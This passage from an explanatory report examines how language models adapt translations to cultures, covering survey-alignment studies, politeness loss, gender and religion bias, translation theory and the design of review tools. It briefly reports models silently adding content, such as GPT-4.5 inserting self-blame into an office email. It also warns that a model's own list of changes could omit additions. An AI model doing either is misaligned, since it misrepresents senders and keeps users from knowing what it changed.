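| Llama 3.3 70B | Eren and colleagues | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 | Eren and colleagues | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Eren and colleagues | 3.15 | 1.78 |

On average, naming the country brought every model's answers closer to that country's. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, it did so for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, with similar increases for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. Its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

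The European failures partly reflect the model's starting point. If its default is already close to Finland, almost any change will move it further away. But the change was large enough that, when the prompt named Finland, GPT-4o was about as far from the Finns as it had been from the average country when the prompt named no country.

One possible reason is that models exaggerate how much groups differ. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of asking GPT-4o mini and a Llama model for interpretations. When the models answered directly, even with a persona, a program usually could not tell which social group an answer represented, except on personality. When the models predicted how a group would answer, the program could often identify the group with more than 90% accuracy, far more reliably than it could from people's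 predictions. An adaptation prompt similarly requires the model to predict what Finnish or Indian readers would find natural.

A test of newer models gave mixed results. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Naming one of six countries in the prompt brought seven of the models closer to that country's real results overall, by 16.7% for GPT-5 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4, while Llama 3.1 got 27% worse. For France, the combined error of the eight models rose by nearly 14%, and every model that answered as a French person ended up closer to the United States than to France.

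They also found that, with no country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. GPT-4 had looked most like New Zealand and Australia on the other researchers' map, so which country a model most resembles apparently depends a good deal on the questionnaire.

None of these models was translating, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict how a model will behave in longer tasks. Translating a text does not normally require an opinion on respect for authority. The results matter more when an adaptation prompt lets the model change what characters do, as when Llama-3 8B replaced sex with marriage. Even a perfect score would only place the model at a country's average, and most readers differ from that average. The email prompt that called all of Japan collectivist also ignored differences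 within a country.

### Direct translation has biases too

Naming a culture may encourage stereotypes, but a direct translation also keeps any prejudice in the source. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), native speakers checked machine translations of English documents, half of which expressed stereotypes and half of which contradicted them. They gave the top mark for preserving meaning to 90% of the Chinese translations and 79% of the Japanese ones. A faithful translator should preserve prejudiced statements, because softening them would misreport the source, but doing so makes them available to new readers.

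A direct translation also keeps the source culture's manners, which can make a polite person sound rude. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American student who addresses a professor by his first name to be friendly. A Japanese reader may find the literal translation slightly impolite. Tenzer and colleagues expected translations from plain prompts to have this weakness because training rewards models for matching existing translations, which favours literal wording over social context.

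Havaldar and colleagues trained separate programs for each language to rate politeness, intimacy and formality, using texts that native speakers had labelled. They then had several systems translate messages with a direct prompt, and calculated how strongly the ratings of the translations correlated with those of the originals. Google Translate had the highest average correlation, 0.58, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did about as well as each other. Results were worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

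The translations also varied less in politeness than text by native writers. On a politeness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.20 for native Japanese messages but only 0.09 for messages translated from English into Japanese. Very rude and very polite messages both moved towards the middle.

This is good evidence that direct translation loses differences in tone, but weaker evidence that it makes people sound rude. The correlation measures whether the politest English messages became the politest Japanese ones. It would stay high even if a system made every Japanese message ruder by the same amount, so it can't establish whether a professor in Tokyo would take offence.

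Quality also varies with the languages involved. Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, tested open models on 24 translation directions. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had an average COMET score of 0.81 between closely related languages and 0.76 between other languages, a gap of 0.05. The smallest models scored 0.51 and 0.41, a gap of 0.10.

The same researchers counted biases in the translations and found more in less widely used languages such as Gujarati and Kazakh. Their software flagged a translation if a sensitive word or name appeared in it but not in the human reference, or in some cases in the reference but not in the translation, and the two texts differed enough in meaning. A mistranslated festival name could meet both conditions. Some of the bias they counted may therefore reflect poorer translation quality in these languages,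 which calls more for better training in them than for a warning about prejudice.

### Gender, religion and class

Translation can force a model to specify something that the source leaves open. In English, "the doctor" can be a man or a woman, but Spanish normally requires a choice between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. Even when the English sentence uses "her" to show that the doctor is a woman, a model may use the masculine form because it associates doctors with men.

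*HALF* (2025) includes a test for this, with sentences that either fit or contradict stereotypes about occupations. The main score is:

ΔG = accuracy on stereotypical sentences − accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences

Suppose a model gets the gender right in 90% of sentences about male doctors and female nurses, but in only 60% of sentences about female doctors and male nurses. Then ΔG is 30 percentage points. A model that is wrong equally often in both groups scores zero, so this test separates stereotyping from poor translation better than counting errors does.

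These sentences test ordinary translation. There seems to be no experiment that translates the same texts with a direct prompt and an adaptation prompt and then compares the characters' gender, religion and class. There are only a few examples, such as Llama-3 70B turning Joey's Jewish roommate into a Hindu and other models turning Easter into Eid. Those changes follow fairly directly from an instruction to suit India or Pakistan, but they also assign everyone the majority religion.

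Changing a character's name can also change their apparent class. When Llama-3 8B renamed Monica Geller as Nalini Goyal, it gave her a surname associated with the Agrawals, a traditionally merchant community in northern India. Many Indian surnames suggest a caste or region, so readers can infer something about a character's background even from a surname the model picked at random. If a model always picks surnames from the same few communities, its translations may leave out low-caste families, even if they contain no offensive language.

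A test could start with texts whose characters vary in gender, religion and occupation, and translate each text several times with the adaptation prompt and several times without it. Annotators from the target country would record what they could infer about each character. If female engineers became teachers, or if all the surnames suggested wealthy families, comparing the two sets would show whether the adaptation prompt was responsible.

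### What to compare an adaptation with

No version of a text is neutral, so it matters what an adaptation is compared with. Suppose a publisher has a model move a story about a family in Leeds to Lahore, and the mother, an accountant in the original, now stays at home. Comparing the adaptation with the source shows that the model removed her job. Comparing it with the same model's direct Urdu translation shows whether the adaptation prompt caused the change. If human translators given the same instructions also removed her job, the instructions may be at fault.

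Each comparison would mislead on its own. An evaluator who looked only at the source would count addressing a Japanese supervisor by surname and title as a distortion, and one who looked only at a direct translation would accept the rude use of a first name as normal. Texts by native writers are a better guide to manners, and Havaldar and colleagues use them this way, but native writers also have prejudices. A human adaptation is closest to what a publisher would otherwise buy, but it is expensive and different translators will produce different versions.

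Adaptations should not avoid typical details entirely. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so a collection of stories set in India should probably have many Hindu characters. Making every character Hindu is harder to defend, especially if the original characters had several religions. Fiction does not have to match a census, but comparing the two can help show when a model's choices are lopsided.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

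The best-tested remedy for lost politeness is to ask the model to preserve the style of the original. Havaldar and colleagues compared this with a method of their own called RASTA. For an English message, RASTA estimates where a native Japanese message with the same level of politeness would lie in a numerical map of meaning and style. It then puts the five nearest native examples in the prompt. These are the correlations for politeness, by target language:

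| Translation into | Direct prompt | "Preserve style" prompt | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The simple instruction helped most with Japanese, where the direct prompt had done worst, and RASTA brought all four languages to about the same level. Ordinary quality scores hardly changed. For intimacy, RASTA averaged 0.55, only slightly better than the simple instruction's 0.53. RASTA also requires a collection of native texts labelled for politeness, which many of the languages with the worst translations probably lack.

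Sayeedi and colleagues cite 2024 research by Sant and colleagues, which found that language models showed more gender bias than conventional translation systems and often defaulted to masculine forms. Better prompts helped, but they reduced the bias by at most 12%.

Eren and colleagues tried to improve on prompts that only name a country by having software repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that brought the models' survey answers closer to people's real answers. The best method cut Llama 4's average distance from the real answers from 2.01 to 0.82 and also helped three of the other four models, but for Llama 3.3 70B the simple sentence "You are a citizen of" followed by the country worked better. They tested the prompts on countries that the software had not used to develop them, but with the same ten questions, so the prompts may improve answers to those questions and do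 little for anything else the models write.

Other promising methods still need to be tested for stereotyping. One is to describe the situation without mentioning the national culture, as the results from Merx and colleagues suggest. Another is to use lists of local names, like those Azime and colleagues compiled, and to include names from minority communities.

Suchdev and Lovato recommend that people from the culture review the models' output, but they warn that fluent, plausible text makes subtle errors harder to spot. Reviewers would also need to see many adaptations together to notice repeated details like the clay pot.

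## When adapting is fair and who should decide

Reviewers of adaptations need a standard for accepting or rejecting changes. Translation theorists have argued for decades about what it should be, mostly with novels and the Bible in mind. They disagree about how much a translator owes to the author and how much to the reader, and they say less about what a translator owes to the people a text describes.

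### The case against adapting

Venuti's objection to domestication, which brings a text towards the reader's culture, is about more than lost local colour. Venuti (1991), in *Genealogies of Translation Theory*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Publishers, reviewers and readers praise a translation when it reads as if nobody had translated it.
2. To achieve this, a translator has to rewrite the foreign text to fit values and habits of expression that its new readers already have.
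3. The smooth style hides the rewriting, so readers believe they are meeting the foreign author directly.
4. They therefore form a picture of the foreign culture that is partly a picture of their own.

In a later passage, Venuti calls the result an "ethnocentric reduction" of the foreign text (quoted in Munday, *Introducing Translation Studies*, 2016). "Emily made hot cross buns for Easter" is an extreme case, because the reader in Leeds never learns that the story was about Hindus.

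The best reply starts from Venuti's own view that all translation domesticates to some degree, because readers judge what is foreign by their own standards. He writes that foreignising translations are equally partial but "flaunt their partiality instead of concealing it". If the main difference is concealment, a translator who says openly that a text has been adapted answers much of the objection. For example, an adapted picture book labelled "based on a story from India" misleads fewer people than the same book labelled "translated from Hindi".

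The argument also depends on which culture is more powerful. In *Translation as cultural politics*, Venuti (2009) wants translation to disrupt dominant values in the receiving culture, not to preserve the source for its own sake. That makes sense for an Italian novel published in New York. But when a teacher in Karachi translates an American maths problem into Sindhi, keeping the dollars and the tooth fairy hardly challenges a dominant culture.

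Venuti also admits that foreignising translation was first meant for an educated elite. He traces it to Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian who lectured on the subject in 1813, when most middle-class Germans preferred Gothic tales and sentimental novels. A method designed for highly educated readers may not suit patients reading about their tablets.

Adapting a translation can also be unfair to the author, even when no culture is at risk. People treat a translation as the author's words and hold the author responsible for them. A translator who adds a claim without permission therefore makes the author answer for something they never said, as GPT-4.5 did when it added self-blame to an office email. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, partly protects authors from this by letting them object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour or reputation.

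Translators who defend adaptation can reply that literal wording also attributes to authors things they did not say. Nord gives the example of *porneia*, a Greek word Paul uses when he tells the Corinthians what to avoid. English Bibles often translate it as "fornication", which means sex outside marriage, and German Bibles often use *Unzucht*, an obsolete legal term for punishable sexual practices. Both translations match the Greek word, but their readers receive different instructions. English readers may think Paul old-fashioned, while German readers may agree with him and assume he means somebody else.

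This is a good reason to change an author's words to keep the claim, but not to change the claim itself. Nord herself says that translators must not turn the author's intentions into their opposite. She also expects that authors who trust a translator may consent to adaptations, which is a fair defense of adapting when someone has asked the author.

### The case for adapting

Nida begins with the reader. Nida (1964), in *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, makes an argument that goes like this:

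1. A translation exists to get a message across to particular readers.
2. Its accuracy therefore depends on what those readers understand.
3. Readers differ in what they know, so the same wording can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another.
4. A translator who wants to be accurate has to fit the wording to the readers.

The steps are plausible, but they support explanation at least as well as substitution. "Gujiya, the sweet fried pastries" lets readers understand what the author said, whereas "hot cross buns" is easy to understand but changes the message. Nida would accept this, and he warns that versions unfaithful to the content can be especially dangerous when the translator conceals the "slanting".

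Nida nevertheless thought that very literal translations did more damage, because they were more common and so hard to read that few people used them. He wrote that translators made them out of ignorance or oversight, but usually knew what they were doing when they adapted too much. That may have been true in 1964, but a model can now add an apology or move a festival without anyone deciding that it should, so Nida's reason for worrying less about excessive adaptation no longer holds.

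According to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), Newmark accused Nida of being too considerate to readers at the author's expense, and wanted "expressive texts" translated faithfully even if some readers could not follow them. Newmark (1991), in *Translation as Means or End*, offers a more flexible rule: the more important the language of a text, the more closely one should translate it. He applies this to sentences and phrases as well as whole texts, so a translator could keep strictly to the wording of a guarantee but rewrite the slogan above it.

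Another defence of adaptation is based on the translation's purpose, or *skopos*, an idea developed by the German theorists Reiß and Vermeer. They describe two translations of an American campaign speech. One, for Hispanic voters in the United States, asks them for their votes. The other, for newspaper readers in Spain, reports that the candidate asked for votes. Reiß and Vermeer think the translator should choose between them by purpose, since neither is right in itself. On similar grounds, they defend adding polite phrases when translating American business letters into German, because German readers expect them.

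The translation scholar Anthony Pym objected that this would produce "mercenary experts" who fight for any purpose that pays. Nord's answer is loyalty, which works reasonably well for a human translator, but a model usually knows nothing about the author beyond the text and little about the readers.

The 1963 charter of the International Federation of Translators requires translators to render the idea and form of the original faithfully, but states that faithfulness does not exclude adaptation that makes the deeper meaning felt in another country. Few translators would object to this, whether they favor faithfulness or adaptation, so it settles very few cases.

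### The people a text portrays

Nord's principle of loyalty covers authors, clients and readers. But many texts are also about other people, whom a translation may harm even if they never see it. Venuti's worry about false pictures of foreign cultures covers some of these people. Nida also wants every person in a text to keep the individuality and personality that the author gave them, including signs of social class. However, this preserves the author's portrait even when it is unfair.

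The interests of the people a text portrays can conflict with the author's. Suppose a politician gives a speech calling immigrants criminals. A faithful translation spreads the insult to a new audience. A softer one would spare the immigrants for the moment, but it would also make the politician seem more moderate and deprive the immigrants of evidence against him. A faithful translation with a comment beside it would probably serve them better.

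Readers' interests can conflict with theirs too. In Roman Polanski's film *The Fearless Vampire Killers*, a young victim holds up a cross to an old vampire, who answers that it is useless because he is a Jew. In the German version, he says he is too old. Reiß and Vermeer use this to illustrate how translators consider an audience, and suggest that the aim was to avoid associations with recent German history. The change spared German viewers some discomfort. No single representative could have spoken for all Jewish viewers. Some may also have been glad of the change, since antisemites have long portrayed Jews as bloodsuckers. Others could object that Germans had cut a Jewish joke by a Jewish director who survived the Kraków ghetto as a child.

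An adaptation can also favour one person in a text over another. The model added a confession to the email about the late report, which helped the colleague who ran the dashboard and hurt the writer.

The people portrayed have the strongest grounds to object when the adapter adds something, such as a stereotype or a false detail, because neither the author nor the facts required it. This would include the offensive words that models have attached to some nationalities in stories. They have weaker grounds for asking a translator to remove something the author said, because readers then cannot judge the author for it.

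### Four texts with different stakes

The strength of these arguments depends on whether the translation is used in a court, a clinic, a classroom or a shop. The table lists which changes seem acceptable when the translator has no special instructions.

| Text | References | Manners | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | Keep, and explain separately | Keep | Keep |
| Medical leaflet | Change examples if the advice stays the same | Change | Keep |
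| School problem | Change if the story still makes sense | Change | Change the story but keep the mathematics |
| Advertisement | Change | Change | Change the appeal but keep the facts about the product |

When a witness statement is translated, the court wants to know what the witness said, and a mistake could send the accused to prison. Even replacing Holi with Easter could destroy an alibi, because the festivals fall on different dates. The witness's manner of speaking also matters, because a hesitant witness who sounds confident in English may seem more credible than she should.

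Under the code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, an American body, members should not add, omit, explain or paraphrase, and should keep hedges, false starts and repetitions. They should also keep culture-bound terms that have no direct English equivalent, and a lawyer who doesn't know a word such as gujiya can ask what it means.

An example from Tenzer and colleagues shows the drawback of this strictness. Asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock, a Japanese employee who is doubtful may answer 可能です, "It is possible." An English reader could easily take this as a yes. In an ordinary email, "That may be difficult" might be a helpful translation. In a lawsuit over the missed deadline, it would settle the question that the court has to decide. The translator should write "It is possible" and leave any explanation to a note or an expert. Vermeer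 would similarly show a judge both readings of a smudged will.

In a medical leaflet, the reader's understanding comes first, because a patient who misreads the instructions may take the wrong dose. Nida says some translations have an imperative purpose and must be so clear that nobody can misunderstand them. A leaflet about blood pressure that warns against salty foods such as crisps could mention papad and pickle for readers in India. The advice is the same, and more readers will recognise their own diet in it.

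A model that has learned to replace foods with more familiar ones could do so in a leaflet that warns against grapefruit. Grapefruit changes how the body handles certain medicines, so naming a different fruit would make the warning useless. Moving a morning dose to the evening for patients who fast during Ramadan may be sensible, but a doctor or pharmacist has to decide that. A translator also shouldn't leave out a sexual side effect because readers might find it embarrassing.

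In its 2009 guideline on medicine leaflets, the European Commission similarly accepts that literal translations can be hard to understand, and asks for faithful ones that allow some regional flexibility but keep the same core meaning. The guideline also describes a test in which at least 16 of 20 people should be able to find and understand each important point. But a company can test a leaflet in just one language, so patients may receive translations that nobody has tested with readers.

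A school maths problem allows more freedom to adapt because its author is not claiming that the events in it, such as a child losing a tooth, really happened. Adapting it can also help pupils. Suchdev and Lovato cite research suggesting that pupils who have to work out an unfamiliar setting have less attention left for the mathematics, and that they may feel the problem was written for somebody else.

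The mathematics limits what an adapter can change. In the original problem, the tooth fairy pays Sharon $1 for some teeth and half as much for others. Converting the dollar into rupees at the market rate would make the problem harder, because the result would be an awkward number to halve. The added difficulty is a minor problem on a worksheet but a serious one in an exam that compares pupils across countries. The International Test Commission's guidelines therefore call for evidence that test items mean the same to each group and a record of any changes.

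The pupils' own interests can conflict as well. A model that replaces Easter with Eid for a class in Pakistan makes the problem more familiar to most pupils, but a Christian pupil may lose the one problem that mentioned her festival. A teacher can fix this by including both festivals, which is easier in a whole worksheet than in a single question.

The company behind an advertisement is usually both author and client, so it can approve almost any change to its message. A translator can replace the cheese shop's "Will you brie mine?" with a different joke, or move a sale to a local holiday. But the price, ingredients and refund terms are promises to customers, so they must stay the same unless the company changes the offer.

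People portrayed in advertising may have the least protection. If a British travel company asks for an advertisement about Japan that will appeal to British families, a model might fill it with geisha and samurai. Neither the company nor the families would have much reason to complain, since the company gets its bookings and the families see what they expected. Any objection would have to come from someone else.

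### Who chooses when a tool adapts silently

Reiß and Vermeer give the final decision to the translator, who knows both cultures. When a person pastes an email into a chatbot for translation, nobody fills that role. The developer's training influenced how the model translates, a company that builds a translation tool may have added instructions, and the user typed a sentence or pressed a button. The model may change a detail that none of them chose to change.

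The sender often cannot read the translation, and the recipient has not seen the original. Live translation is even harder to check because the conversation keeps moving. Tenzer and colleagues extend their warning about default translations to the systems built into Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Apple's AirPods.

In a 1991 article, Nord argued that translators must not deceive readers by breaking the conventions of translation without telling them. She thought these conventions varied between cultures, but probably few office workers expect a "translate" button to add confessions they did not write. A translation tool should therefore keep the content unless the user asks for more. It has more freedom with politeness, since writing Japanese requires choosing a level of politeness.

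The sender should have the final say on what a translated message claims, because they will have to answer for it. Readers from the target culture are better judges of whether the message sounds rude. When a text describes a group, its members should be able to correct errors and stereotypes that the adaptation introduced, but not to rewrite a witness's evidence or an author's criticism.

### Settings, marked changes and review

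Tenzer and colleagues propose a "culture-aware" setting so that users choose cultural adaptation openly, rather than getting it as a hidden default. The setting could be a simple switch or a menu of profiles such as "Japanese workplace" and "US workplace". Either would be easier than writing a long prompt, and users would at least know that the tool might change more than the language.

If there is a single switch for cultural adaptation, someone who turns it on to get the right form of address might also get an invented apology. A profile for a whole country could also build in the stereotype that everyone there works the same way. Separate controls for references, manners and content would be safer, although many people would leave them at the default.

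Some products already have narrower controls. DeepL's *How to use the formality feature* explains that users of its web translator can choose an automatic, formal or informal tone for the languages that support it. This setting changes how polite a translation sounds without requiring the user to choose a national culture. DeepL also lets business customers edit translations before saving them, which helps only if someone can read the result. Amazon's translation service can replace swear words with a string of symbols. This changes the content, but only when the customer requests it, and readers can see that something is missing.

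There is little evidence about how people would use a cultural setting. Tenzer and colleagues tested prompts rather than a setting, and participants in Glikson, Asscher and Harush's experiments only imagined having such software.

Translators have marked their changes for centuries. The King James Bible uses italics for words that the translators added to make sense of the original. Nord and Berger added the bracketed word in "[new] creation" because modern readers might not know the early Christian idea that a new creation had replaced the old one. The brackets take up almost no space and let readers ignore the addition.

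Brackets are much less useful for omissions and substitutions. They would also spoil an advertisement and might confuse a patient. It would often be better to show the sender the changes before the message goes out. For the late report, the tool could display, "I added a phrase that accepts some blame. Keep it?" To report changes reliably, the tool would need to compare the translation with the original, because the model's own list of changes could omit the added phrase.

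Openness will not satisfy everyone, either. Venuti deliberately mixed archaic language and modern American slang in his translations of the nineteenth-century Italian writer Iginio Ugo Tarchetti, so that readers would notice the translator. Reviewers could see what he had done, but they disagreed about it. According to Munday, some appreciated the approach and others attacked the books for not reading smoothly.

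Reviewers from the target culture can catch mistakes that neither a switch nor a bracket would reveal. Suchdev and Lovato want teachers to ask whether a practice belongs to the culture, whether a substitution repeats a stereotype, and whether pupils would find the problem meaningful or alienating. The need for such review is growing. They cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 37% of teachers said they used generative AI for work, and report that India's national education council has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades into 22 languages.

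Reviewers cost money, and they may be hardest to find for the languages in which models make the most mistakes. Reviewers also disagree, as the Polanski joke suggests, so one person's approval is weak evidence that a community would accept a text. A school could reasonably have two teachers look through a term's worksheets together instead of checking every line. For a leaflet about a dangerous drug, a pharmacist should compare every instruction with the original, and patients should then try to follow the translation.
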